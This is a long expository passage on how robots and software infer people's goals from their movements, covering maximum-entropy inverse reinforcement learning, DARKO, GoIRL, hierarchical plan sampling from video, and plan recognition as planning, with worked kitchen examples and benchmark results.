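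The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, each treated as a state, and 22 features described the segments and the turns between them. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and destination. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the softmax rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

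Maximum entropy is only slightly better than the softmax rule at predicting the most likely route. Its advantage is larger for estimating the probabilities of routes, which are used in Bayes' rule. The difference in average log probability means that a recorded route typically had nearly three times the probability under maximum entropy as under the softmax rule.

The destination changes only where the route ends, so the model uses one set of weights for every trip. It also uses those weights for all 25 drivers, even though their preferences may differ. Later researchers have learned several reward functions, each for a different scenario, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field.

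### From part of a route to a destination

If the destination is unknown, the soft values give the probability of each one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive actions means adding up terms of the form R + V(next state) − V(current state). The intermediate values cancel, leaving only those at the start and at the person's current position:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(R(path so far) + V(here → g) − V(start → g))

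The exponent measures how much reward the person has lost by taking this path to g instead of the best one. If she is on an efficient route to g, the reward so far and the value of the rest add up to about the value she started with, so the exponent is near zero. A detour makes it negative. Once the values are computed, the observer needs only two per goal, one for where she started and one for where she is now, however long the path is. If the costs are the same for every goal, the reward so far drops out of the comparison.

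In the kitchen, with the kettle three tiles east and the door three tiles north, one step east adds nothing to the woman's total path cost if she wants the kettle and 2 if she wants the door. With shortest-path costs in place of the soft values, the weights are 1 for the kettle and e⁻² for the door, so the probability that she wants the kettle is 0.88. It rises to 0.98 after a second step east. The softmax rule gave 0.88 and 0.99 for the same two steps.

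The two rules disagree if she then walks back to where she started. Her four steps carry the same penalty for either goal, and her remaining distance to each goal is the same as at the start, so the kettle's probability returns to the prior of one half. Under the softmax rule with a fixed goal, it was 0.81.

The example uses shortest-path costs because the exact sum over routes might not converge. In a large open room, each extra step multiplies the number of possible routes by about four but the weight of each route by only 0.37, so long, wandering routes would together outweigh all the direct ones. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can fail to converge even when every reward is negative. A designer can avoid this by raising the costs or limiting route length.

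A test of the destination formula used taxi trips that ended at one of five places around the city, with a prior based on past trips. In one example, a driver heading west has made very poor progress towards the three eastern destinations, so those become improbable. The route so far fits both western destinations, so their relative probabilities depend largely on the prior.

*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to people on foot. The features now describe the surroundings, and the model learns which of them people prefer to avoid. For example, if recordings show people stepping around wet floor, the model learns a cost for wet floor, and the detour no longer misleads the robot about where the person is going. Because the costs are attached to features rather than particular places, the model can also make predictions after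 someone moves the furniture, or in a building where no recordings have been made.

The forecast averages over the person's possible goals to give the chance that they will be in each spot at each moment. The robot can then penalize paths through likely spots when it plans its own route. The pedestrian paper balances the robot's travel time against disruption to people and reports a measurable improvement. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) evaluates a pedestrian model on weeks of indoor movement data.

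These methods assume that the robot knows where the person is, but cameras and tracking software make mistakes. *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) therefore treats the person's true positions as hidden. Its model forecasts movement from noisy tracks and from uncertain labels for parts of the scene, such as pavement.

### Learning the goals as well

A destination model still needs a list of destinations. Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called DARKO that builds this list from video recorded by a camera on the person's hat. It starts with no states, goals or known effects of actions. As the wearer moves about, DARKO adds new positions to its map and records what she picks up and puts down. When she stops, it adds the place to its list of goals and adjusts its reward weights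 to fit the path that led there.

In DARKO, the state includes the person's position, the objects they are holding and the type of room where they last stopped. Two people at the same spot are therefore in different states if one is carrying a mug and the other a textbook, and their likely destinations can differ. DARKO calculates the goal probabilities with the destination formula but leaves out the reward accumulated so far.

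The test data came from two homes, two offices and a laboratory, and included about 200 activities and 19 objects. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the wearer's true goal. Three trained classifiers were used for comparison, and the table shows the best one for each place.

| Place | Equal probabilities | Best rival | DARKO | DARKO with hand-labelled stops and actions |
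|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Home 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Office 1 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Office 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Laboratory | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

DARKO performed best in every setting, but only narrowly in the second office and the laboratory. Better detection would have helped it more than better reasoning. The software recognised only 56% to 71% of actions correctly, and replacing its detections with hand labels raised the probability given to the true goal by 0.27 on average. Information about objects also helped. In the first home, with hand labels, a version that used only position gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.85 for the full model, although the position-only version did slightly better in the laboratory.

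DARKO cannot predict a goal the first time the wearer goes there, because the place is not yet on its list of goals. It also treats any stop as a goal, even a pause in the hallway to answer the phone. Prediction was probably easier on these recordings than it would be in ordinary life, because the wearers followed scripts they had helped to write.

### Planning beside trained predictors

Most motion forecasters for self-driving cars are now neural networks trained directly on recorded tracks. Typically, the network takes a map and the last two seconds of a road user's movement, and outputs several possible paths for the next few seconds. It doesn't need a reward function or solve an MDP. Planning takes more computation, so it is worth using only if it improves the forecasts or works where a trained network would not.

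*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts maximum-entropy IRL inside such a network. One part of the network uses the lanes, the drivable areas and the movements of nearby vehicles to assign a reward to each square of a 25-by-25 grid. The soft value recursion turns these rewards into a policy with nine actions: moving to any of the eight neighbouring squares, or stopping. GoIRL draws 600 plans from the policy, turns them into smooth paths and groups them into a few forecasts. The network also infers where the plans are likely to end, but these goals are only a few seconds ahead, so GoIRL may forecast that a driver will turn left without representing that she is going to the supermarket.

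On Argoverse, a benchmark of recorded city driving, the main score is the distance in metres between the real endpoint and the nearest of six forecasts, plus a penalty if the model gave that forecast a low probability. GoIRL scored 1.80, and the best conventionally trained model in the single-model comparison scored 1.84. Without the penalty, the errors were 1.17 and 1.19 metres.

GoIRL's lead was larger on nuScenes, another driving benchmark, where forecasts cover six seconds. The best of its five predicted paths had an average error of 0.86 metres, compared with 1.02 for the next best method and 1.45 for an older IRL predictor that processed the map as an image. Much of GoIRL's accuracy therefore comes from changes other than the planner, and Pei and colleagues attribute much of the gain over the older IRL method to the way GoIRL processes lanes.

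GoIRL's more distinctive contribution concerns roads that change. Pei and colleagues took a recorded scene and marked part of the free road as undrivable to simulate a barricade. GoIRL moved its forecasts to the route still open, while a conventionally trained model, which also had information about drivable areas, kept predicting paths through the blocked section. Ziebart and colleagues had promised this benefit for pedestrians in 2009. But the comparison consists of selected scenes, with no overall error rate, so it isn't clear how often the advantage would appear on real roads.

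Rewards can also help train a predictor that has no planner. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026) trained an established neural network for pedestrians with rewards for staying close to the recorded paths. It did better than the same network with standard training on every benchmark they chose. However, the reward measures forecast quality, so the result is little evidence of whether people behave like planners with their own goals.

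Planning has a clearer role when there is no training data. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) predicts a moving target's path from a map, a list of possible goals and shortest-path costs. The target may change its goal at any step, much as in Baker and colleagues' switching model. The method also infers the rationality parameter, so the designer does not have to set it. For each goal, it keeps a range of possible values and shifts towards higher ones when the target moves efficiently.

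They tested it on 500 simulated paths with 45 possible goals, in which the target chose a new goal every 30 to 100 steps. The full method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.34, twice the 0.17 of an older planning method with a fixed goal and a fixed rationality parameter. Allowing only the goal to change gave 0.31. Inferring only the rationality parameter gave 0.16, no improvement, because if the goal is assumed to be fixed, a change of goal looks like sloppy movement. Each update took under two milliseconds on a desktop computer, without a graphics card.

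These results show that inferring the goal and the rationality parameter together is practical, but the simulated targets moved according to the same softmax model that the method assumes. The physical tests used a drone and a four-legged robot. Yin and colleagues also compared their method only with other planners, so their results don't show how it would compare with a trained network on recordings of real pedestrians.

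## How can sampled hierarchical plans recover intent from video?

Most of the systems above predict the next place a person will go. Someone who wants a drink of water has to visit several places in turn, and a robot that has inferred only the first can't predict what she will do there. *Inferring Human Intent from Video by Sampling Hierarchical Plans* (Holtzen, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to infer the whole plan from part of a video. A computer draws a possible plan at random, simulates how a person following it would move, and compares the result with the video. Plans that fit well gain probability. The video is RGBD, meaning the camera records each point's distance as well as its colour, so software can place people and objects in three dimensions.

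Four of the five researchers, including Zhao and Holtzen, had already set out the mathematics in a short note, *Represent and Infer Human Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* (2015). They wanted to overcome the limits of two existing approaches. Computer vision treated action recognition as classification, which works only for actions with a distinctive appearance. Logical plan recognition can reason about goals, but it typically assumes that anything not known to be true is false, and it handles uncertain observations badly, such as a 70% probability that an object is a mug. They wanted to reason about goals while allowing for this uncertainty. Their method uses the same principle as inverse planning with an MDP, but the hypotheses are plans with several levels.

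Zhao and colleagues use *probabilistic programming*. The designer writes a program that makes random choices and produces behaviour, and a general-purpose inference routine works out which choices probably led to the behaviour in the video. The designer can change the inference routine without rewriting the model of the person. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that inference in such a program is correct or optimal.

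### The scene as a tree

The scene is modelled as a tree in which each object is a child of whatever supports it. While the mug stands on the table, it is a child of the table, and when the woman picks it up, its branch moves to her hand. Zhao and colleagues call this tree a *spatial parse tree*. A planner can use it to check facts such as whether the mug is within reach.

Video may not show some facts, such as whether a mug on a table has water in it. The program flips a weighted coin the first time the answer matters and stores the result, so the mug stays full or empty for the rest of that simulation. Another simulation may get the other result. In simulations where the mug is full, the simulated woman drinks at once. If the real woman carries the mug to the water dispenser instead, those simulations fit the video badly, and the observer can conclude that the mug was probably empty.

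Strictly, the tree represents what the person believes about the scene. The 2015 note presents beliefs, intent and actions as linked unknowns, where the observer should be able to infer any one from the other two. With a separate tree for the person's beliefs, the observer could in principle explain why she looks for a mug in the wrong cupboard.

### Intent as a grammar

A *temporal And-Or graph* is a grammar of tasks. Its And nodes list steps to do in order, and its Or nodes list alternatives with probabilities. The lowest nodes are single actions. Pei, Si and colleagues had used the same structure for video in *Learning and Parsing Video Events with Goal and Intent Prediction*. They defined the single actions by relations that a computer can check in the image, such as a person's pose and contact with an object.

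A small graph for drinking water might have these entries:

- Drink water (And): get something to drink from, fill it, drink.
- Get something to drink from (Or): the mug, 0.7; a glass, 0.3.
- Fill it (Or): at the dispenser, 0.6; at the tap, 0.4.

Choosing one branch at every Or node gives a *parse graph*, which is one complete plan. Its prior probability is the product of the weights on the chosen branches, because And nodes involve no choice:

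P(parse graph) = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

The plan with the mug and the dispenser has a prior of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The priors for the other plans are 0.28 for the mug and the tap, 0.18 for the glass and the dispenser, and 0.12 for the glass and the tap. Another Or node above "drink water" can list the other things she might want to do, with a probability for each. The same graph then supplies the hypothesis set and the prior for both goals and plans.

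A grammar is much shorter than a plan library that lists every plan in full. Ten two-way choices need 20 branches but produce 1,024 plans. A grammar also links steps that are far apart, which the short action history in McGhan and colleagues' astronaut model could not do. In a parse graph, fetching the mug stays linked to its purpose however long the woman takes.

But the Or choices in this small grammar are independent, and real choices often aren't. If the glasses are too tall to fit under the dispenser, the grammar still gives that combination of glass and dispenser a probability of 0.18. The *hierarchical task network* (HTN) rules it out. An HTN is a set of recipes for breaking tasks into smaller ones, with the conditions that must hold before each step. *Inferring "Theory of Mind" from Videos*, a project page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), describes the HTN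 as a kind of temporal parse graph, so the two terms overlap, but it helps to think of the And-Or graph as the source of the probabilities and the HTN as the source of the conditions.

One way to combine them is *rejection sampling*. The computer draws a plan from the grammar, checks it against the conditions, and discards it if it breaks one. In the example, 18% of the draws fail. Discarding them raises the probabilities of the other three plans in proportion, so the plan with the mug and the dispenser rises from 0.42 to 0.51. Rejection sampling is simple but wasteful when the conditions are strict. If only one draw in a thousand is valid, the computer needs about a thousand draws for each usable plan.

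### From a plan to a simulated walk

The example in the 2015 note is a person who wants to drink water. The planner turns this intent into five steps: walk to the mug, grasp it, walk to the dispenser, fetch water, drink. Each step changes the scene, which affects which steps are possible next. Grasping the mug moves it from the table to the person's hand, so that the person can fetch water. Fetching water fills the mug, so that the person can drink. If the person had started with an empty mug in hand, the plan would begin with the walk to the dispenser.

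The camera records where the person's body is, which these steps do not yet specify. To simulate a walk, the method uses a path planner called RRT*, short for rapidly-exploring random tree, with the star marking a version that improves its paths as it runs. The planner starts a tree of short path segments at the person's position. It repeatedly picks a random point in the room, finds the nearest part of the tree, and grows a new branch a little way towards the point, unless the branch would hit an obstacle marked on a *collision map* of the room. If the new branch offers a shorter route to nearby branches, the planner reconnects them through it. After enough random points, the tree contains a nearly shortest path to the mug.

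RRT* finds one good path between two places, whereas value iteration covers every action in every state. It also works in continuous space, without dividing the floor into tiles. This makes it practical to simulate a long plan in a cluttered room. But RRT* gives no probability for any other path, so the likelihood has to be calculated another way.

Zhao and colleagues write the full posterior as

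P(Y | X_obs) ∝ P(Y) · δ(X_pred = f(Y, B)) · P(X_obs | X_pred)

Y is the parse graph, X_obs the observed movement and X_pred the simulated movement. B is the collision map, and f is the set of planners that turn a plan into movement. The middle term, δ, equals 1 if the simulated movement is what the planners produce for that plan, and 0 otherwise. The last term is the likelihood, which must allow for differences between the observed and simulated movements because nobody will follow the simulated path exactly.

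### Comparing two walks

Comparing the positions of the real and simulated people at each second can be misleading if they walk at different speeds. Suppose the simulated woman is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres along the path at successive seconds. The real woman takes the same path but stops for two seconds to read a message, so her positions are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 metres. At the fourth reading they are 2 metres apart, even though the real woman has not left the path.

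*Dynamic time warping* removes the difference in timing. It pairs the points of one path with those of the other, in order, and can pair several points on one path with a single point on the other. Here it pairs all three of the real woman's readings at 1 metre with the one simulated reading at 1 metre, and every distance is zero. The computer finds the best pairing by filling in a table:

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

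d(i, j) is the distance between point i on the observed path and point j on the simulated one, and D(i, j) is the smallest total distance for pairing everything up to those two points. The three options are to advance along the observed path, along the simulated path, or along both. Dividing the final total by the number of pairs gives the mean distance between the paths.

Pairing the simulated path with the video also labels the frames, because each stretch of the path belongs to a known step of the plan. The observer can tell which frames show the walk to the mug and which show the walk to the dispenser, without a separate classifier for either.

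A person who slows down near an object may be about to pick it up, but time warping discards this change in speed. Yan and Ding end *Inferring Human Intent from Video by Sampling Hierarchical Plans*, a slide presentation named after the 2016 paper, by asking whether changes in speed could be used.

Comparing an unfinished walk with complete simulated paths can favour nearby goals. Suppose the kettle is 3 metres ahead of the woman's starting point, the back door is 6 metres ahead on the same line, and she has walked 2 metres towards them. Her movement so far fits both goals perfectly. But if the pairing must run to the end of both paths, her last position is paired with every remaining point on each simulated path. The mean distance is then 0.25 metres for the kettle and about 1.4 metres for the door, because the door is further away. Yan and Ding describe comparing the observed path with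 the complete simulated path, which would have this bias. The usual remedy is to let the pairing stop at the point on the simulated path that best fits her current position, which makes both distances zero.

### From a distance to a probability

A Gaussian, or bell curve, converts the mean distance d into a likelihood:

P(X_obs | X_pred) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The width σ is the model's tolerance. Suppose the woman is holding the mug and could fill it at the dispenser or at the tap. The grammar above gives these plans priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Her path so far is on average 0.2 metres from the simulated walk to the dispenser and 0.5 metres from the one to the tap.

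With a width of 0.25 metres, the likelihoods are exp(−0.32) = 0.726 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.436 and 0.054, so the probability of the dispenser is 0.436 / 0.490, or 0.89. Other widths give very different probabilities for the same distances.

| Width σ | Likelihood, dispenser | Likelihood, tap | Probability of the dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.135 | 0.000004 | 0.99998 |
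| 0.25 m | 0.726 | 0.135 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 m | 0.923 | 0.607 | 0.70 |
| 1 m | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.62 |

When the width is very large, the path hardly matters and the answer returns to the prior of 0.6, but when it is very small, 30 centimetres are enough to determine the answer. Because the width is squared, halving it multiplies the weight of the evidence by four on a logarithmic scale.

Much like the rationality parameter β in an MDP, the width determines how much a departure from the ideal counts against a goal. It has the advantage of being in metres, so a designer can estimate it by recording people on known errands and measuring how far they stray from the simulated path. But it has to cover camera error, rough simulation and the person's own wandering, which can all differ between rooms.

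The MDP's parameter penalises wasted effort, while the Gaussian's penalises distance from one particular path. If a table stands in the middle of the kitchen with an equally short route on either side, an MDP treats both routes as equally good. But if RRT* happens to simulate the left-hand route and the woman goes right, she may be a metre away from the simulation on average. With a width of 0.25 metres, that cuts the likelihood to about 0.0003 of its maximum, even though she is walking efficiently to the simulated goal. Running the planner several times for each plan would help, since its random points will sometimes lead it round the other side. Conversely, the Gaussian barely penalises a woman who dithers back and forth within 10 centimetres of the path, whereas an MDP would penalise each wasted step.

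### Reweighting the particles

A realistic grammar produces too many plans to simulate them all, so the computer samples a limited number, called *particles*. Each particle is one hypothesis about the plan and the scene, and has a weight. As more video arrives, the computer multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the new movement, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Yan and Ding compare the algorithm to a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something hidden, and note that it follows only the most likely explanations over time.

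When the woman comes in to get a drink, her first few steps go towards the mug on the table and away from the glasses in the cupboard, so particles that include a glass lose weight. The particles that differ only in where she will fill the mug all begin with the same walk, so they keep their relative weights of 0.6 and 0.4 until she has picked up the mug and turned. After that, the distances in the example begin to change their relative weights. The robot can therefore be almost certain of the current step and still unsure about the next one.

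A mean distance doesn't grow with the length of the walk, so ten metres walked 0.2 metres from the path count no more than one metre at the same distance. Multiplying the weights at each update lets evidence build up, but only if each update uses new footage. If the computer compared the whole path again each time, it would count the early steps repeatedly. With a width of 0.5 metres, scoring the same walk five times would raise the dispenser from 0.70 to 0.92 with no new information.

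Sampling can also miss the woman's actual plan. If that plan has a prior of 1%, a set of 100 particles will contain no copy of it 37% of the time. More video can't then raise its probability, because there is no particle to reweight. The same thing happens if the computer drops a particle early to save time and the woman turns out to be following that plan. Adding a few fresh draws from the grammar at each update reduces the problem but requires more simulation.

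The particles let the observer reason about the plan and the scene together. Suppose the camera gives a 60% chance that an object is a bowl and a 40% chance that it is a mug. The woman then carries it to the water dispenser. People do this half the time with a mug and one time in twenty with a bowl. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the mug and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the bowl, so the chance that the object is a mug rises to 0.20 / 0.23, or about 87%, even though the image is no clearer.

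### Tests of the method

Holtzen and colleagues tested the method in a 3D environment. The prediction task had 30 candidate intents, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. They compared the method with two simple rules, which Yan and Ding describe. The first predicts that the person's goal is the nearest candidate in the scene. The second also uses prior weights based on knowledge of actions, so it can prefer a likely goal to a slightly nearer one.

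The rules are good choices because they isolate different parts of the method. The second uses prior knowledge but never simulates a walk, so comparing the method with it indicates how much the simulation adds. In a kitchen, the nearest-goal rule fails when a person walking to the door passes the kettle, because the kettle is briefly the closest goal. Simulating the walks should avoid that mistake, since her path to the door doesn't bend towards the kettle. Neither rule reasons about obstacles, so beating them is weaker evidence for the method than beating an MDP-based method would be. Baker and colleagues' last-movement heuristic was a much stronger baseline because it contained a planner.

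Yan and Ding note, with a question mark, that accuracy decreases with more observation, although more video should normally make a goal easier to guess. The bias towards nearby goals can't easily explain this, since that bias is worst early in the walk. One possible cause is the loss of particles. If the computer drops the true plan after an awkward first few steps, later video can't bring it back. Another possible cause is that a person strays further from the simulated path as the walk gets longer and more complicated, so the optimal plan fits less and less well. The remedy would be more particles in the first case and a better model of walking in the second.

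Holtzen and colleagues also compared the inferred intent with human judgement and report that the two match well. This supports the claim that the method reasons about plans in a human-like way. Like the maze experiments, the comparison doesn't measure how often the people or the method were right.

The last tests used the inferred intent to improve the computer vision that supplied the evidence. For action recognition, the software had a window from three seconds before the action to three seconds after it. Because the window includes what happened next, this tests recognition rather than prediction. The baseline was a 2013 method that combined wavelet features, which summarise movement at several time scales, with temporal logic describing how actions relate to one another, so it also had some knowledge of sequence. According to Yan and Ding, the plan-based method was better when the action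 involved an object. A likely reason is that an action such as drinking has conditions in the scene tree, including a full vessel in the hand, while a wave or a stretch has none. Some of the benefit may come from the hand-written grammar, which already lists the actions that can follow each other, rather than from the simulated walks.

The plan also helps track objects that the camera can't see. A mug often disappears behind the hand that picks it up. Software that tracks only the mug's appearance may lose it or record it as still on the table, but a plan in which the woman has just grasped the mug implies that it is moving with her. Holtzen and colleagues report that the inferred intent gave useful cues for both tasks.

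### What the designer has to assume

The largest assumption is that the task grammar is available in advance. Zhao and colleagues state that the robot has the task network from the start, and Yan and Ding list this as the method's main disadvantage, since it can learn the branch weights only if the tree structure is given. For example, someone must specify that people fill mugs at dispensers before the robot can infer that a person intends to do so. In exchange, the method has no fixed limit on a plan's number of levels or its duration. According to the CBMM page, the method will recognise flexible actions with little training, which is plausible because the grammar replaces much of what a classifier would have to learn from examples.

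Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka argue in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* that matching actions against a plan library cannot account for failed attempts or new ways of doing things, although 18-month-old children can infer what someone meant to do from a failed attempt.

The method also assumes that people plan optimally and know the scene perfectly. Because of the second assumption, it cannot represent a person's mistaken beliefs about the scene, so it cannot use them to explain why someone opens the wrong cupboard. Perfect knowledge is a reasonable approximation for someone in their own kitchen, but a poor one for a visitor, who will open three cupboards before finding a mug. The simulated visitor goes straight to the right cupboard, so the real visitor's search looks like evidence for some other plan.

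The third assumption, that a person follows one plan at a time, rarely holds in kitchens. The woman puts the kettle on, empties the dishwasher while it boils, and comes back to make the coffee. Even if the steps within each plan stay in order, two plans of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three such plans in 756,756. In 2015, Zhao and colleagues called inferring interleaved plans an untouched problem. To a robot that can't do this, each switch between jobs looks like a deviation from the plan it has inferred.

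Even with a good grammar, body position gives limited information about intent. RRT* simulates almost the same walk to the kettle as to the pan beside it, so the inference depends mostly on the prior until the person does something that only one plan includes, such as carrying the kettle to the tap. Gaze would help earlier, but people do not always look at the objects they are using.

### Learning the grammar from recordings

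If writing the grammar is the bottleneck, it can be learned instead. Before Holtzen and colleagues published their method, Pei, Si and colleagues had learned their And-Or graph from unlabelled video and used it to infer goals and predict actions. Researchers took two further steps in 2017.

The first was in predicting household activities. The system learned a grammar of steps, such as reaching for a cup and then moving it, from recordings of people doing everyday tasks. It combined this with a spatial graph of the person's action, the objects involved and what each object can be used for. To predict what comes next, it used an Earley parser, an algorithm from linguistics that reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a list of the words that the grammar allows next. Here the parser lists possible next steps instead of words. This avoids having to simulate a walk, but the system can predict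 an order of steps only if its learned grammar allows it, whereas a planner can work out a new route or sequence from the conditions on each action.

The second concerned people interacting with each other. Software extracted rough skeletons from videos of two people and learned a grammar for each type of interaction, such as a handshake. The training needed only weak supervision, meaning that people did not have to label every part of every movement. The software proposed a division of the interaction into parts and changed it piece by piece at random, favouring changes that fitted the recordings better. The robot then sampled parse graphs from the grammar in real time and used them as plans for its own movement in response to the person, whereas Holtzen and colleagues sample plans to explain what somebody is doing.

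Recent work on remotely controlled robots keeps the hierarchy but drops the grammar. *I See What You Want* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to name both the operator's current action and the wider "mission" it serves. The training data have 6,600 recorded episodes, with 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions. Missions average about 1.4 actions, so most are much shorter than fetching a mug, filling it and drinking. The model learns how actions fit together from labels that another vision-language model drafted and people reviewed. The paper describes deciding whether two actions belong to the same mission as a commonsense judgement. For example, if someone picks up an apple next to an empty basket, the apple is probably going in the basket.

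## How can an observer allow for bad plans, changed plans and plans it was never given?

Suppose the kettle is broken and the woman boils water for her coffee in a saucepan. If every coffee recipe in the observer's plan library uses the kettle or the espresso machine, the observer has to conclude that she is cooking something else or has no plan. The designer could add recipes for the saucepan and the microwave, but people can improvise more plans than anyone will write down.

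### Replacing the library with a planner

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the observer's plan library with a list of possible goals and a description of every available action: what must be true beforehand, what the action changes and its cost. A planner, software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then generates plans as the observer needs them. If the description includes the fact that a hob heats whatever is in a pan, the planner can work out for itself how to make coffee with a saucepan. The designer has to list the actions and goals, but not the ways of combining them. Designers can still use an existing library, because *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate libraries into action descriptions.

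In the 2009 method, a goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. Other actions can come in between, so the observer doesn't need to see every action. In one example, somebody starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees her move from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

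To check this, the software turns the observed actions into extra goals. It finds the best plan for reaching C, then the best plan for reaching C that also makes the observed moves in order. If the second plan is worse than the first, the software removes C from the list.

Finding the optimal plan can be slow. On puzzles where someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 words, the exact method took over 20 minutes per problem. A rough estimate without search took less than half a second, and the list of words it had not ruled out overlapped with the exact method's list by 74% to 94%, depending on how many actions the observer had seen.

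### From a cost difference to a likelihood

The 2009 method rules out a goal after one wasted step. If the person takes a roundabout route, it may rule out every goal on the list, including the true one. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal g, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observations O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs is

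Δ = cost(g, with O) − cost(g, without O)

If the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(−βΔ). They have to add up to 1, so

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The likelihood is one half when the observed actions make no difference to the cost. It is higher if avoiding those actions would have raised the cost, and lower if taking them raised it. β plays the same role as in the softmax rule.

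One of their illustrations can be adapted to the kitchen. The kettle is three tiles straight ahead of the woman, the fridge is two tiles to the left of the kettle, and the sink is two tiles to its right. Each step to a neighbouring tile costs 1, β is 1 and the three goals have equal priors. She takes one step forward, then one to the left.

| Observed | Goal | Cost with O | Cost without O | Likelihood | Posterior |
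|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Kettle | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| | Fridge | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| | Sink | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Forward, left | Kettle | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| | Fridge | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| | Sink | 7 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The 2009 method would keep all three goals after the first step, since a step forward is on a shortest route to each. The new method ranks the kettle highest, because only someone going to the kettle would have needed a longer route to avoid that step. After the second step, the fridge becomes the most likely goal, but the others remain possible.

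The likelihoods are approximate because the method compares only one plan of each kind. The woman has ten shortest routes to the fridge, three of which start forward and then left. If she chose among the ten at random, the likelihood would be 0.3, but the formula gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and either each kind has a single best plan or the best plans of the two kinds differ in cost.

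This approach works with any standard planner, which it runs twice per goal. Baker and colleagues' method instead needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a path observed without gaps. However, the planners used here assume that every action succeeds and that both the person and the observer know the initial state completely. Ramírez and Geffner later extended the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes and partly hidden states in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*.

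In tests on the block puzzles, an optimal planner always ranked the hidden word among the most likely, but with only a tenth of the actions visible, the word was tied with five others on average. Each problem took 20 to 35 minutes. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but with half of the actions visible it ranked the hidden word top in only 54% of problems. It did much better in a kitchen test, where the task was to infer whether a simulated person was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used. It took less than two seconds, and the right meal was among its top answers at least 88% of the time.

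All of these observations came from computer-generated plans, which probably makes a method that assumes people plan like computers look better than it would on plans made by people. Newer test sets still have this problem. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) keeps the 2009 definition of the task but generates several plans for each goal, so that the data are less biased towards one planner.

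### People who plan a few steps at a time

The cost-difference method can handle wasteful plans, but not plans that fail. Suppose the woman wants cereal and a white coffee, but pours all the milk in the house over the cereal. No plan that includes this action ends with a white coffee, so the cost of complying with the observation is infinite. The probability of her true goal therefore drops to zero at a point when she could use help.

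Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, deal with this by changing where the mistakes come from. In the softmax model, a person knows the best action and sometimes picks another. In theirs, the person does what she planned, but she may not have planned far enough. The model works in four steps:

1. The person draws a search budget at random, which limits how many possible future states she examines. With the settings in the main experiments, the average is 38.
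2. She searches from her current state, usually examining states that look cheap first. The measure is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, she adopts the partial plan that leads to the last state she picked, which will usually be a promising one.
4. She carries out that plan, and searches again when it ends or when something unexpected happens.

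*Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) uses this model to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. It keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, each containing one possible goal and one partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS searches again only for particles whose plans have run out. It then reweights all the particles by how well their predicted states match the observed one. The observer therefore plans only about as far ahead as the modelled person does, rather than all the way to every goal.

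SIPS can also recover from losing particles. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the high-weight ones, drops the rest, and then proposes changes to the survivors. One kind of change replaces a particle's goal with one close to the person's current state, which can bring back a goal that SIPS dropped earlier. Another replans from about the point where the particle's plan diverged from the person's actual path.

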